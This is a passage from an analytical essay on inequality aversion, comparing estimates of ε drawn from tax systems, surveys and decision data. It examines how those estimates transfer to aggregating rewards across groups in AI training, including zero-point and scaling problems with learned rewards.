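The problem gets worse if we include the years before 1986. That year's Tax Reform Act cut the top rate from 50 percent to 28 percent, and the implied weight on high earners rose sharply. American values may have changed that quickly. But the reform also removed many deductions, so the old rate may have overstated what high earners paid on an extra dollar. It's also possible that the new law expressed the same values better. Lockwood and Weinzierl don't decide between these explanations.

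The result depends heavily on which year's tax law supplies the weights. Using weights from 2010, one study estimated that Americans would have given up 4.3 percent of the country's economic growth from 1979 to 2010 so that all incomes could grow at the same rate; the figure was about three times as high with weights from 1980. A developer who relied on American tax law would have to explain why one year was a better moral guide than the other.

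Lockwood and Weinzierl give a reasonable defence of looking at income tax. Americans argue about it constantly, and the top rate is often a major issue in presidential elections, so a small group would find it harder to rig than an obscure regulation. But policy doesn't seem to follow the public closely. Only about 35 percent of Americans thought the political process reflected the interests of average citizens, and political scientists have found that policy responds much more to people with high incomes than to those in the middle. In Gallup polls from 1992 to 2014, a substantial majority said that upper-income people paid too little tax. If those answers express settled views, the weights on top earners are higher than the public wants.

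To check whether the views were settled, Lockwood and Weinzierl assigned 200 people recruited online to four groups and asked them Gallup's question. One group answered without being shown any information. The others first saw how income was distributed, how federal income tax payments were distributed, or both. The share who thought that upper-income households paid too little fell sharply among people who saw the tax payments. It also fell among those who saw only how unequal incomes were, which is harder to explain.

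The experiment shows that the Gallup majority might shrink if people knew more about who pays what, but it is too small to establish what a well-informed public would want. The polls therefore can't prove that tax law misrepresents the public. Lockwood and Weinzierl call the evidence inconclusive, so it is also too weak to support the claim that tax law has the public's authority.

### Weights that no single ε produces

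In some countries, no single value of the inequality-aversion parameter fits the weights implied by the tax system. Isaak and Jessen (2023), in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, simulated small tax cuts at each income level under Germany's 2017 rules. The weight was about 2.9 for the poorest 1 percent of households, 2.0 around the 10th percentile and just under 1 at the 20th. It then rose slightly between the 25th and 35th percentiles before falling again. No constant value of η or ε can reproduce this pattern, because with a constant η above 0, weights must fall steadily as income rises.

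The small rise occurs because giving money to the working poor encourages some people to take jobs, which recovers part of the cost, so the method assigns these households a low weight. German lawmakers needn't have thought that someone at the 35th percentile deserved more help than someone at the 25th. Isaak and Jessen also found higher weights for couples than for singles at middle incomes, because tax cuts for couples led second earners to work less. It would be strange to interpret this as a belief that a euro is worth more to society when it goes to a couple.

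The welfare weights also depend on the model of how people work. Isaak and Jessen report that other studies often give low-income working households the lowest weights, sometimes below zero. In their own model, couples decide together and people can make large changes in their hours, and these households get weights only slightly below those of middle-income households. A developer who took welfare weights from this literature would also be choosing a model of the labour market, probably without realising it.

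Governments also pursue aims that the inverse-optimum method leaves out. In *Revealing Inequality Aversion from Tax Policy*, Berg (2021) examined one of these aims, treating people with the same income equally. Women earn less than men on average, so a government that cared only about efficiency and inequality would tax women and men with the same income differently. Governments generally don't, which makes it more expensive to reduce inequality. Researchers using the method then mistake the extra expense for evidence of how much governments dislike inequality.

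To measure the error, Berg used Norwegian tax records from 2010 on about 788,000 wage earners. Women's incomes had responded to an earlier tax reform about twice as strongly as men's (elasticities of 0.10 and 0.05). Berg then calculated the taxes that a government with Norway's apparent priorities would set if it were willing to tax the sexes differently. On average, men's marginal rates would be about 20 percentage points higher than women's.

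Under the actual tax system, 75 dollars taken from someone at the 20th percentile counts as much as 100 dollars taken from someone at the 80th, so a dollar taken from the poorer person has 1.33 times the weight. With separate taxes for men and women, the ratio falls to 1.24. Ignoring equal treatment overstates inequality aversion by an average of 8.4 percent across all incomes.

The correction is small compared with the gaps between American estimates, and it comes from a preliminary paper whose method has to predict how weights would change under a tax system that doesn't exist. A fuller correction could be larger, because sex is only one of the characteristics that governments mostly choose not to use, and age and height also predict earnings. The correction also makes the American puzzle harder to solve, because Lockwood and Weinzierl already found surprisingly little concern about inequality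 in the tax system, and Berg's argument implies that part of that concern is really a commitment to equal treatment.

### What remains for ε

These estimates are still useful for some purposes despite the objections. A reliable negative weight is a reason to change a tax whatever one thinks of inequality, because the change could leave everyone better off. Lockwood and Weinzierl suggest that reformers can also compare the weights in current law with the weights they think are right to see how far policy has to move. That comparison requires a separate source for the right weights.

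Getting ε from a tax system takes one more step, because taxes apply to money. In principle, a researcher could estimate η from taxes and γ from saving or insurance, then rearrange η = γ + ε(1 − γ) to get

ε = (η − γ) / (1 − γ)

With η at 1.78, this gives an ε of about 2.0 if γ is 0.2, 2.6 if γ is 0.5 and 8.8 if γ is 0.9. The closer γ is to 1, the more a small error in it changes ε. If people's choices imply a γ of 1 or more, as in the examples of saving and insurance above, the formula doesn't apply.

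The developer's choice switches from policy A (1 and 9) to policy B (4 and 5) when ε rises above about 0.26. If the equal-sacrifice figure of 1.78 includes some aversion to inequality, policy B is better for any γ below 1. If it describes only the falling usefulness of money, ε is 0 and policy A is better. The inverse-optimum weight of 0.72 implies an η of about 0.1, so ε is at most 0.1 and policy A is again better. A developer who used tax systems to choose between the policies would first have to decide what lawmakers meant by them.

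## What surveys reveal

In a survey, researchers can ask people about the trade-off directly, whereas those who study tax laws have to guess what lawmakers meant. Surveys about income have produced values of η from about 0.1 to over 3, and the wording of the questions seems to account for much of the difference.

### Leaky buckets and imagined societies

The economist Arthur Okun devised the leaky-bucket question in 1975. In the version that Del Campo and colleagues describe, one dollar goes from someone with an income of 5,000 dollars to someone with 1,000, and respondents say how much of it they would accept losing along the way. If η is constant, a dollar is worth 5^η times as much to the poorer person, so the transfer is worthwhile if at least (1/5)^η of the dollar arrives. That minimum share is 45 percent at η = 0.5, 20 percent at η = 1 and 4 percent at η = 2.

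Interviewers start with no leak and increase it until the respondent refuses the transfer. Someone who accepts a leak of 40 percent but refuses one of 50 percent has an η between 0.32 and 0.43.

The main alternative to this question is to ask people to choose between imagined societies, where the more equal society has a lower average income. Suppose half the people in one society have $10,000 and the other half have $40,000, for an average of $25,000, while everyone in the other society has the same income. The two societies are equally good if that shared income is $22,500 when η = 0.5, $20,000 when η = 1, or $16,000 when η = 2.

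This is also a leaky bucket transfer, though respondents may not notice. Moving from the unequal society to one where everyone has 20,000 dollars takes 20,000 from each rich person but gives each poor person only 10,000.

Layard and Oparina report that surveys about transfers usually put η between 0.1 and 0.5, while surveys about imagined societies put it between 1 and over 3. Someone who applied one value of η throughout would give matching answers to both questions. For the incomes of 5,000 and 1,000 dollars, someone with an η in the lower range would refuse a transfer once 15 to 55 percent of it leaked away, while someone in the higher range would refuse only once the leak reached 80 percent or more. The gap can't be due only to researchers asking different people, because Layard and Oparina cite the same study, by Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010), for both ranges.

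Risk aversion may explain part of the gap. In some surveys, people choose the society in which an imaginary grandchild will live. A grandparent who doesn't know whether the grandchild will be rich or poor has a reason to choose the equal society even if they don't object to inequality. If the usefulness of extra money declines at a γ of 1 and the chances of being rich or poor are equal, the grandparent will consider a society where everyone earns $20,000 exactly as good as the unequal one. A researcher would record an η of 1, although the grandparent has expressed no view on how to weigh one person against another. Del Campo and colleagues note that several studies control for risk aversion.

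### Asking what a gain in well-being is worth

None of these questions separates ε from the falling usefulness of money. Layard and Oparina's own survey avoids the problem because it concerns life satisfaction. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey with 2,068 UK adults in August 2025. Respondents rated their own lives from 0 to 10, read how the UK population scores on the same scale, and read that public budgets are limited. Layard and Oparina set the importance of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100 units, and respondents rated each higher step on a dial from 0 to 100.

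The table compares the median answers with the weights that a constant ε of 0.48 would produce.

| Step in life satisfaction | Median answer | Weight if ε = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 82 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 59 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 |

These answers are welfare weights on well-being itself. Under a power mean, the weights are proportional to x^(−ε), where x is the starting level of well-being, so the logarithm of the weight plotted against the logarithm of x is a straight line with slope −ε. Layard and Oparina fitted this line to the seven steps that respondents rated freely and obtained a median estimate of 0.48 for ε.

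At that value, social welfare is roughly the sum of the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction. In their example, one policy raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and another raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9 at the same cost. The second policy produces the larger unweighted gain. But the median weights are 100 for each person in the first group and 50 for each person in the second, so the first policy scores 100,000 and the second 75,000.

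The estimate has a small standard error, 0.013, but this covers only sampling error. Using averages instead of medians raises the estimate to 0.62. Including the fixed first step lowers it to 0.39, and keeping the answers of zero, which Layard and Oparina dropped because zero has no logarithm, lowers it to 0.42.

Many respondents also struggled with the task, and 21 percent said the questions made no sense at all. The estimate for this group is −0.10, compared with 0.61 among people who said the questions made complete sense and 0.68 among those who chose the next-highest rating. The estimate also varies with how difficult respondents found the task, and is −0.09 at the hardest rating and 0.51 at the easiest. Respondents who struggled tended to give every step the same value, so Layard and Oparina think 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality.

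This is plausible, but a convinced utilitarian would also give every step the same value. Someone who thinks a point of life satisfaction is worth the same wherever it goes might well say the questions made no sense. Excluding everyone who struggled could therefore remove some sincere utilitarians along with the people who were confused. It would also tilt the sample towards university graduates, who found the questions clearer and easier.

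Happier people were less averse to inequality. The estimate of ε was 0.53 for people who rated their own lives at 7, 0.32 for those at 8, 0.24 for those at 9 and 0.14 for those at 10. The sample was much less satisfied than the population the survey described to respondents. Twenty percent of the sample scored 4 or less, compared with about 5 percent in the official figures, and only 10 percent scored 9 or 10, compared with about a quarter. So a sample with the official mix of scores would probably have given a somewhat lower ε.

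Happy people may be less egalitarian out of self-interest, but the results for income don't fit that explanation. Estimated inequality aversion is 0.54 for households with at least 60,000 pounds a year and 0.44 for those with less than 20,000. It is also higher for people under 35 (0.55) than for people over 54 (0.36), although the age difference almost disappears in the averages.

### Gambles over life satisfaction

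In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) also asked people in the UK about life satisfaction but found much stronger aversion to inequality. They recruited 300 people, with quotas for age, sex and political party, and analysed 297 responses. Participants read descriptions of five lives, from someone who loves their job and often sees friends and family to someone who can't work and is always lonely. The median ratings of these lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

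Participants then took the role of a policymaker choosing between two policies. One might give everyone a life rated 6, while the other would give some people an 8 and the rest a 4. At first, half the population would be worse off under the unequal policy. Each time a participant rejected that policy, the share fell, first to one in five, then one in ten, one in a hundred and so on down to one in a million.

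The share at which a participant changes their mind shows how much worse they think the loss is than the gain. If they are indifferent when a share p loses, then p × loss = (1 − p) × gain, so the loss counts (1 − p)/p times as much as the gain. In each of the three gambles between living states, the typical participant refused when one in five would lose and accepted when one in ten would. A two-point loss therefore counted between four and nine times as much as a two-point gain, and Cooper and colleagues used a value of 6.1.

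The median participant's average ratio over the three gambles was 4.0. In similar gambles about participants' own medical treatment, the median was only 2.2. Eighty-seven percent of participants showed some aversion to inequality, and its strength was unrelated to their politics.

Layard and Oparina compare the two surveys by setting the value of raising someone from 2 to 4 at 100. With a ratio of 4.0 from the gamble answers, each two-point step is worth a quarter of the one below it, so a rise from 8 to 10 is worth 100/4³, or about 1.6. Two other ways of combining the gamble answers give 7.4 and 12.8 for the same rise. In Layard and Oparina's own survey, it is worth more than 50. If ε is constant, the three figures from the gambles correspond to an ε between about 1.8 and 3.5.

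These values may include more than a dislike of inequality. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose, so some of their caution may have been for themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because the typical ratio was nearly twice as high for society as for the participants' own treatment. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may take extra care with others for reasons other than an objection to inequality, either because real decisions are less predictable than survey questions or because they don't know what others would want.

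People also tend to overrate small probabilities. Someone who reacts to a one-in-a-hundred chance as if it were one in ten will refuse gambles they would otherwise accept. Cooper and colleagues calculated that the median participant would accept a fall in average life satisfaction from 7.45, the UK figure, to 5.69 if everyone then had the same score. After they corrected for typical overrating, the largest acceptable fall in any of their calculations was 0.74 points instead of 1.76. The correction is uncertain because they found no measurements of how people treat probabilities below 1 percent, and many of the gambles used much smaller probabilities.

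A constant ε doesn't fit these answers well. Under a power mean, a two-point loss matters less relative to a two-point gain as everyone's life gets better. At ε = 3.5, the ratio would fall from about 7 in the gamble between the worst lives to about 2.5 in the gamble between the best, but the median ratio was 6.1 in all three gambles.

When the worse outcome was death, the median ratio rose to 30.6, and some participants refused even a one-in-a-million chance of it. These participants may have been refusing to trade lives at all.

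### Risk, inequality and time

The standard model of discounting uses one parameter, η, for attitudes to risk, inequality and time. In *Siblings, not triplets*, Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009) asked over 3,000 people about all three to test whether people treat them alike. (This is Giles Atkinson, not Anthony Atkinson, who devised the measure of inequality.) Attitudes to risk, to unequal incomes in different places and to unequal incomes at different times were only weakly correlated, so Atkinson and colleagues warn that evidence about risk or inequality may be a poor guide to how people weigh the present against the future. In *Risk, inequality and time in the welfare economics of climate change*, Hepburn, Sælen and Atkinson (2008) also surveyed over 3,000 people and concluded that a model with one parameter for all three attitudes is underspecified.

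Cooper and colleagues found a closer link, a correlation of 0.62 between caution for oneself and caution for society. One likely reason is that they used the same kind of gamble to measure both, so anyone wary of gambles in general would score high on both measures. Even with this correlation, about 60 percent of the variation in one attitude is unrelated to the other.

A developer therefore can't learn much about a person's ε from how they handle risk, although Harsanyi's argument links the two. Harsanyi could reply that he was describing how people should reason, and that many respondents don't do so.

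### The split in the published estimates

Del Campo and colleagues searched two databases for studies that infer inequality aversion from surveys or real policies. The search returned 830 papers, and they ended up with 24 studies containing 435 estimates. These estimates are far from independent, since a single study may report a separate value for each year, country or income group.

Almost all the estimates are positive, and few are above 3. They are usually above 1 when people judge a whole tax system or income distribution, and usually below 1 when a specific person, group or country gives money to another. The gap between estimates from income taxes and those from foreign aid fits this pattern. Real and hypothetical choices give similar results, so the difference isn't simply due to people being more generous in surveys than in real life.

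Estimates from foreign aid show that a donor with a modest η can accept a very large leak. Del Campo and colleagues derive an η of 0.52 from Norway's aid to education in Zambia, 89 percent of which went missing, according to one source. At that value, a dollar is worth about nine times as much in a country that is 70 times poorer, so a donor could think the aid worthwhile even if only one dollar in nine arrived. But this reveals Norway's values only if Norwegian officials knew about the leak and sent the money to help the recipients.

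Del Campo and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to impose losses on a donor they can identify, and that they care less about inequality between countries than within their own, where redistribution can seem part of a social contract. The survey by Atkinson and colleagues helps to separate these explanations because it asked about the distribution of income across the world but identified no donors or recipients. Its estimates were between 2 and 3, so an identifiable donor seems to matter more than national borders, although this is only one survey.

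### Why the answers disagree

People may have no single value of ε to report, which could explain the spread. They may care strongly about inequality when they compare societies and much less when they imagine taking money from someone, without having reconciled the two. This explanation fits both the weak correlations that Atkinson and colleagues found and the gambles that no constant ε can match.

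The other explanation is that people have a fairly stable view of inequality, but their answers also reflect other motives that vary with the question. Prudence would then raise the estimates from questions about imagined societies, and reluctance to take from an identified person would lower the estimates from questions about transfers.

The formula η = γ + ε(1 − γ) provides some support for this second account. If the public's ε is 0.48, its η for incomes must be above 0.48 as long as an extra dollar is less useful to people with higher incomes. With a γ of 0.5, η would be 0.74. Yet surveys about transfers usually give an η between 0.1 and 0.5. Respondents who held both views would give a poor person's dollar less weight than their views on well-being imply, although Layard and Oparina treat the two results as similar. Reluctance to take from a donor would explain the shortfall, since Layard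 and Oparina asked only about gains.

The survey's dials may also have lowered the estimate. Someone with an ε of 3.5 would have to rate the step from 9 to 10 at about half a unit out of 100, almost at the "Not at all Important" end of the scale. Many people who would give the worst-off strong priority may still not want to say that about anybody's well-being.

The consistency within each method also supports the second account. If people were inventing their answers on the spot, estimates from the same kind of question would probably be more scattered than those Del Campo and colleagues found. However, correcting for the known distortions has not closed the gap. Atkinson and colleagues controlled for risk aversion and still obtained values of 2 to 3. Even after a correction for overrated probabilities, the figure of 12.8 from the gambles implies an ε of about 1.8, almost four times Layard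 and Oparina's estimate.

A more decisive test would be to ask the same people several of these questions, show them where their answers conflict and see which ones they change. If most people settled on similar values of ε, a developer could reasonably treat those as their considered view. If they stood by all their answers, no single ε would describe their views, however well the survey was worded.

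### Which policy each question would select

Suppose a developer uses each survey result directly as ε, ignoring the differences between income, well-being and reward. The choice switches from policy A (rewards of 1 and 9) to policy B (4 and 5) when ε rises above about 0.26. In the leaky-bucket question, someone with that value would refuse the transfer once a little over a third of the dollar leaked away.

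| Question | Usual result | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a transfer may leak away? | 0.1 to 0.5 | A or B |
| Which imagined society is better? | 1 to over 3 | B |
| What is a one-point gain in life satisfaction worth? | 0.48 | B |
| Which gambles over life satisfaction are acceptable? | about 1.8 to 3.5 | B |

Only the question about transfers could lead the developer to deploy policy A. A developer who wanted that result could justify using this question by pointing out that replacing A with B takes reward away from one identifiable group.

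The choice of respondents could matter too. Layard and Oparina's median estimate is 0.14 among people who rated their own lives at 10 and 0.17 among widowed people, so both groups would select policy A. Both groups are small, and their averages are above 0.26, so this is weak evidence that they really disagree with everyone else.

For other pairs of policies, the result could depend on which statistic the developer takes from a single survey. Suppose the alternative to policy A gives both groups a reward of 3.9. Policy A scores higher than that (4.04) at Layard and Oparina's median of 0.48, but lower (3.75) at their average of 0.62. They prefer the median partly because it fits the idea that the median voter's view should be decisive, so a developer who followed them would deploy policy A partly because of a theory about voting.

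## Whether the estimates fit a machine's rewards

ε often means something different in an AI objective than in an economic study, so a number copied from one to the other may not fit. An estimate based on incomes may already include the diminishing value of extra money, and an estimate from any scale depends on where that scale puts zero. Estimating ε from decisions described in the system's own rewards avoids only some of these problems.

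### Counting diminishing returns twice

Suppose a system hands out small cash grants, and its reward for each person is the square root of that person's income. One person has 10,000 pounds a year and another has 40,000, so their rewards are 100 and 200. The square root corresponds to an individual curvature γ of 0.5, so an extra pound raises the poorer person's reward about twice as much as the richer person's.

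The developer now finds a study that puts the income elasticity η at 0.5. If η reflects only the falling usefulness of money, a pound should count twice as much for the poorer person. The rewards already produce this ratio when ε is 0. If the developer also sets ε to 0.5, the poorer person's reward gets an extra weight of (200/100)^0.5 = 1.41, and the pound counts 2.83 times as much. The system then behaves as if η were 0.75.

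If η also includes some aversion to inequality, using it as ε can cause an error in either direction. By the formula that links the three parameters, the effective income elasticity becomes γ + η(1 − γ), which is too high when η is below 1 and too low when η is above 1. At η = 2, for example, a pound should count 16 times as much for the poorer person, but setting ε to 2 makes it count only 8 times as much. The correct ε would be 3. The developer has still counted the falling usefulness of money twice, but the same exponent has a weaker effect on rewards because the two rewards differ by a factor of 2, while the incomes differ by a factor of 4.

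In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) infer welfare weights from PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. They explain that if a researcher wrongly assumes an extra peso does everyone equal good, the estimated weight on a household is roughly its true weight multiplied by how useful a peso is to it. They avoid this by measuring benefits as changes in the logarithm of consumption. A household's weight then falls by 0.14 percent for each 1 percent rise in its income. If consumption rises in proportion to income, the weighted value of an extra peso falls by about 1.14 percent. A developer who applied the 1.14 figure to a logarithmic reward would count most of the fall twice, because the logarithm already produces a fall of about 1 percent.

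Most rewards in AI training don't depend on income in any known way, so the developer has no γ to put into the formula. In *APPA*, a group's reward measures how well an answer matches the group's opinions. An income study could supply ε for such a system only if people had the same aversion to inequality in every kind of benefit, and if matching opinions were a good measure of benefit.

### Rewards without a zero

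Layard and Oparina avoided the problem of γ by asking about life satisfaction, but their estimate of 0.48 for ε depends on the scale running from 0 to 10. Their respondents valued the step from 3 to 4 at 83 and the step from 9 to 10 at 49. If the scale had run from 1 to 11, these steps would have started at 4 and 10, and the same answers would imply an ε of about 0.58.

Rewards that a developer learns from comparisons don't even have a labelled zero. The usual method is to ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between the two rewards matters:

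probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers have rewards of 3 and 1, people should prefer the first about 88 percent of the time. The prediction is the same for rewards of 23 and 21, so the developer cannot determine which pair is right from any amount of comparison data.

Adding the same constant to everyone's reward can change how the product of rewards ranks policies, but not how the sum ranks them. At ε = 1, which ranks by the product, policy B (4, 5) beats policy A (1, 9) by 20 to 9. If the developer adds 20 to every reward, the products become 21 × 29 = 609 for A and 24 × 25 = 600 for B, so A wins even though ε and everyone's preferences are unchanged.

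| Constant added | Policy A | Policy B | B wins if ε is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 9) | (4, 5) | about 0.26 |
| 11 | (12, 20) | (15, 16) | 1 |
| 20 | (21, 29) | (24, 25) | about 1.6 |
| 100 | (101, 109) | (104, 105) | about 6.7 |

The weights depend on the ratio between rewards, and adding the same constant to every reward brings that ratio closer to 1. With a large enough constant, any fixed ε gives almost the same ranking as ε = 0.

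Zhong and colleagues face this problem because their method needs positive rewards. They add the same constant to every party's reward and acknowledge that the choice of constant may change which policy is best. Their condition sets only a minimum, so if the learned part of the reward lies between −10 and 10, any constant above 10 will do. With a constant of 11, rewards run from 1 to 21, so at ε = 1 a unit of reward can count up to 21 times as much for one party as for another. With a constant of 30, it can count at most twice as much.

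Choosing ε by ethical argument doesn't solve this. Even with a perfect argument for ε = 1, the developer could deploy either A or B depending on a constant that isn't part of the argument. The cases people use to test a value of ε also depend on where zero is set. At ε = 2, a gain to someone with a well-being of 1 counts 25 times as much as the same gain to someone at 5. If the same two lives had scores of 21 and 25, it would count only 1.4 times as much. Someone who accepts ε = 2 based on the first pair of scores hasn't accepted it for a machine whose rewards resemble the second pair.

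### Which rules each kind of measurement permits

A rule for combining rewards shouldn't change its ranking when the numbers change in a meaningless way. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, list which power means meet this requirement under different assumptions about measurement. They draw on a 1980 theorem by the economist Kevin Roberts, which also requires, among other things, that the rule respect unanimous preferences. They add the condition that the rule treat everyone alike.

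| What we can compare between people | Power means allowed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because everyone has their own scale | None |
| Who is better off, but not by how much | The lowest or the highest level |
| Sizes of gains and losses, but not levels | The sum |
| Gains, losses and levels, with an arbitrary zero | The sum, or the lowest or highest level |
| Gains, losses and levels, with a real zero | All |

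The fourth row is like temperature in Celsius. We can say how many degrees hotter one city is than another, but not that 20 degrees is twice as hot as 10. The fifth row is like length, where "twice as long" does make sense. Any finite ε above 0 requires the fifth kind of measurement, because it weights people by the ratio of their rewards.

If a developer fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, each group's rewards have their own arbitrary constant, so they belong in the third row at best. Adding 20 to only the first group's rewards turns policy A into (21, 9) and policy B into (24, 5). The lowest reward is now higher under A, so even the Rawlsian choice changes from B to A, while A's sum is still one point higher. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by using the same constant for every party, but that amounts to assuming that the parties' zeros match.

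Even the third row may allow too much, because the Bradley–Terry model measures the size of a preference by how consistently people choose. A group that picks its favourite 88 percent of the time gets a reward difference of 2, and a group that does so 73 percent of the time gets a difference of 1. The first group may just read the answers more carefully. If consistency doesn't measure how much people care, then gains aren't comparable between groups, and the table allows no rule.

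So a developer can't solve the problem by choosing ε = 0, even though ranking outcomes by total reward doesn't depend on where zero is set. It would also be odd to adopt utilitarianism because of a weakness in the data. A better response is to find out more about what the rewards mean. Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave this question to philosophy but note that it affects every system that relies on human feedback.

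### Fixing the zero or changing the rule

Some quantities, such as survival chances, meals and hours of tutoring, have a real zero. A system that allocates ventilators, meals or tutoring can use these quantities directly, and their power mean is at least well defined.

For answers from a language model, one could set the zero at an outcome that everyone values at nothing. Aouad and colleagues assume such an "outside option" in their model of users. Getting no answer is a natural candidate, but it is worse for someone who has nobody else to ask than for someone with a doctor in the family, so this zero may not mean the same thing to both. An answer worse than none would also have a negative reward, which a power mean can't handle in general. Aouad and colleagues don't face these difficulties because they rank answers by average utility, which doesn't require a zero.

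The developer could instead use a rule that ignores a common constant. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, a 2024 paper on combining people's rewards, proposes rules with this property that also satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle. One rule of this kind is

W = −(1/κ) × ln(average of e^(−κx))

where a higher κ gives more weight to those with less. This rule switches from policy A to policy B when κ rises above about 0.064, whatever constant the developer adds to everyone's reward. However, doubling all the rewards halves the tipping point to 0.032. The power mean has the opposite strengths: it ignores the unit and depends on the zero. As the fourth row of the table implies, only the sum and the two extremes can ignore both. The developer also couldn't take κ from the economic studies, because ε depends on ratios and κ on differences.

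Echenique and colleagues want inequality aversion to rise with society's welfare, so they let the unit affect the ranking. In the simplest version of their rule, which applies to survival chances, the score is the average divided by (1 + average − lowest). Policies of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.5) score 0.36 and 0.43, so the more equal one ranks higher. If a crisis cuts every chance to a tenth, the scores are 0.048 and 0.045, and the less equal one ranks higher. This may be a good rule for a hospital, where a chance of 0.01 has a definite meaning, but it would be hard to justify for rewards with an arbitrary zero and unit.

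### Estimating ε in the system's own units

A developer who can't find a real zero can still estimate ε using the same rewards, with the same constant, that the system will use. Suppose an official prefers policy B to policy A. With no constant, the developer infers an ε above 0.26. With a constant of 20, the official is choosing (24, 25) over (21, 29), and the developer infers an ε above about 1.6. Each estimate leads the system to choose B when the system uses the rewards from which that estimate was made. A value from a survey or a moral argument isn't fitted to the system's rewards unless someone has worked it out in those units.

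The adjustment is only approximate. An official whose ε is 1 is indifferent between (1, 9) and (3, 3), and between (4, 16) and (8, 8). If the developer adds 20 to every value, the first judgement implies an ε of about 7.2 and the second about 3.5. The official would seem less averse to inequality when people are better off, but only because of the added constant. An estimate in the system's own units is therefore most reliable for decisions similar to those it came from.

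Pardeshi and colleagues show how to make such estimates from two kinds of data. In both, the researcher knows how much each person benefits from each option, and all benefits are positive. The first kind also includes the overall score the decision-maker gave each option. The second, which is more common, includes only which of two options the decision-maker chose.

The method looks for the power mean that best reproduces the scores or choices. It can also estimate how much weight the decision-maker gave each person, in case some people counted for more than others. These extra weights greatly increase the amount of data needed:

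| Data | Everyone's weight is known | Weights are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scores | Doesn't grow with the number of people | Grows like n × log n |
| Choices between two options | Grows like log n | Grows like n × log n |

Here n is the number of people affected. Raising n from 1,000 to 1 million doubles log n but multiplies n × log n by 2,000. The number of people matters even when their weights are known, because with many people the preferred option can switch several times as ε rises. A single choice may then fit several separate ranges of ε.

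These results guarantee that, with enough data, the fitted rule will predict new choices of the same kind almost as well as any power mean could, but they don't guarantee a precise ε. If every past choice had a tipping point below 0.1 or above 2, any ε between those values would reproduce all of them, and the developer still wouldn't know whether to deploy policy A or B. This uncertainty could do the most damage in other domains, where Pardeshi and colleagues suggest using the learned rule to imitate a decision-maker.

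In their simpler model of mistakes, the decision-maker picks the wrong option with a fixed probability, and the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2 × that probability)². An error rate of 10 percent raises the requirement by about half, and an error rate of 25 percent quadruples it. Their more realistic model makes errors likelier when two options are nearly equally good:

probability of choosing option 1 = W₁^τ / (W₁^τ + W₂^τ)

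W₁ and W₂ are the two options' scores under the power mean, and τ measures how reliably the decision-maker chooses the option with the higher score. At ε = 1, policy B scores 4.47 and policy A scores 3. A decision-maker with τ = 1 would choose B 60 percent of the time, while one with τ = 10 would choose it 98 percent of the time. The researcher estimates τ together with ε.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method on data from an American non-profit that delivers donated food. Earlier researchers had learned how much each of 18 people (donors, volunteers, staff members and representatives of recipient organisations) valued sending a donation to each of hundreds of organisations, based on features such as travel time and local poverty. Pardeshi and colleagues then picked a value of p and a set of weights, generated noisy scores and choices from them, and checked whether the method could recover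 what they had picked. Because they picked these values themselves, the experiment doesn't reveal the non-profit's own ε.

With scores, the estimates approached the true value as the data grew and the noise fell. With choices, the fitted rule also predicted well, but the estimates of p varied more when the true p was −1.62 (ε = 2.62) than when it was 1.62 (ε = −0.62). Pardeshi and colleagues suspect that changing p affects the fit less when p is negative (ε above 1). This is a problem because most of the ethical principles that limit ε point to values of 1 or more. It is less serious if the values that fit equally well would also lead the system to the same decisions.

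The method has two limits that matter for AI. It treats everyone's benefits as known, but the stakeholders' values in the food data came from a model fitted to pairwise comparisons, so the zero-point problem arises again. Pardeshi and colleagues also warn that the method could require too much computation to be practical for a country of around 100 million people.

The method doesn't test whether the decision-maker's rule is good. In the experiment with scores, it also recovered a true ε of −1.72, which favours the better-off. Pardeshi and colleagues write of imitating "a successful decision maker", but someone has to choose whose decisions to study and judge their success by another standard.

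### How much a comparison can reveal

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) suggests that developers often collect too little data to apply any inequality-averse rule, however they choose ε. If each person compares only one pair of options, developers can find the average benefit of each option, but not how unequally that benefit is spread.

Suppose half of all users like jokes in an answer and half dislike them, and the same is true of long answers. A developer who asks each user about only one of these features will see an even split on both. If the users who like jokes also like length, a long answer with jokes will please half the users and annoy the rest. If the users who like jokes dislike length, the same answer will give everyone one thing they like and one they don't. The average benefit is the same in both cases, so the difference matters only under an inequality-averse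 rule. To tell the cases apart, the developer has to ask the same users about both features.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of users under fairly mild conditions. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also work. The developer could then apply any welfare function. Zhong and colleagues allow a similar choice by recording which party each comparison came from, but their labels can't be used to measure inequality among the members of a party.

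Questions put to decision-makers can also leave out too much. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that when an egalitarian chooses which of two people should receive something, the answer depends on how the rest of the allocation works. An egalitarian choosing between Ann and Ben favors whichever of them wins fewer of the other cases. A researcher who looked at each choice separately could therefore record opposite preferences for someone who had applied the same principle throughout. To estimate ε from such choices, the researcher has to count everything Ann and Ben receive that the decision-maker had in mind.

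### Auditing a programme's values

Björkegren and colleagues also estimate values from decisions, but they attach welfare weights to kinds of household instead of fitting one ε. PROGRESA began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about 20 dollars, if they met conditions such as regular school attendance and doctor visits. It ranked households within poor communities by a poverty score. A high rank could mean either that a household would gain a lot from the money or that its gains counted for more.

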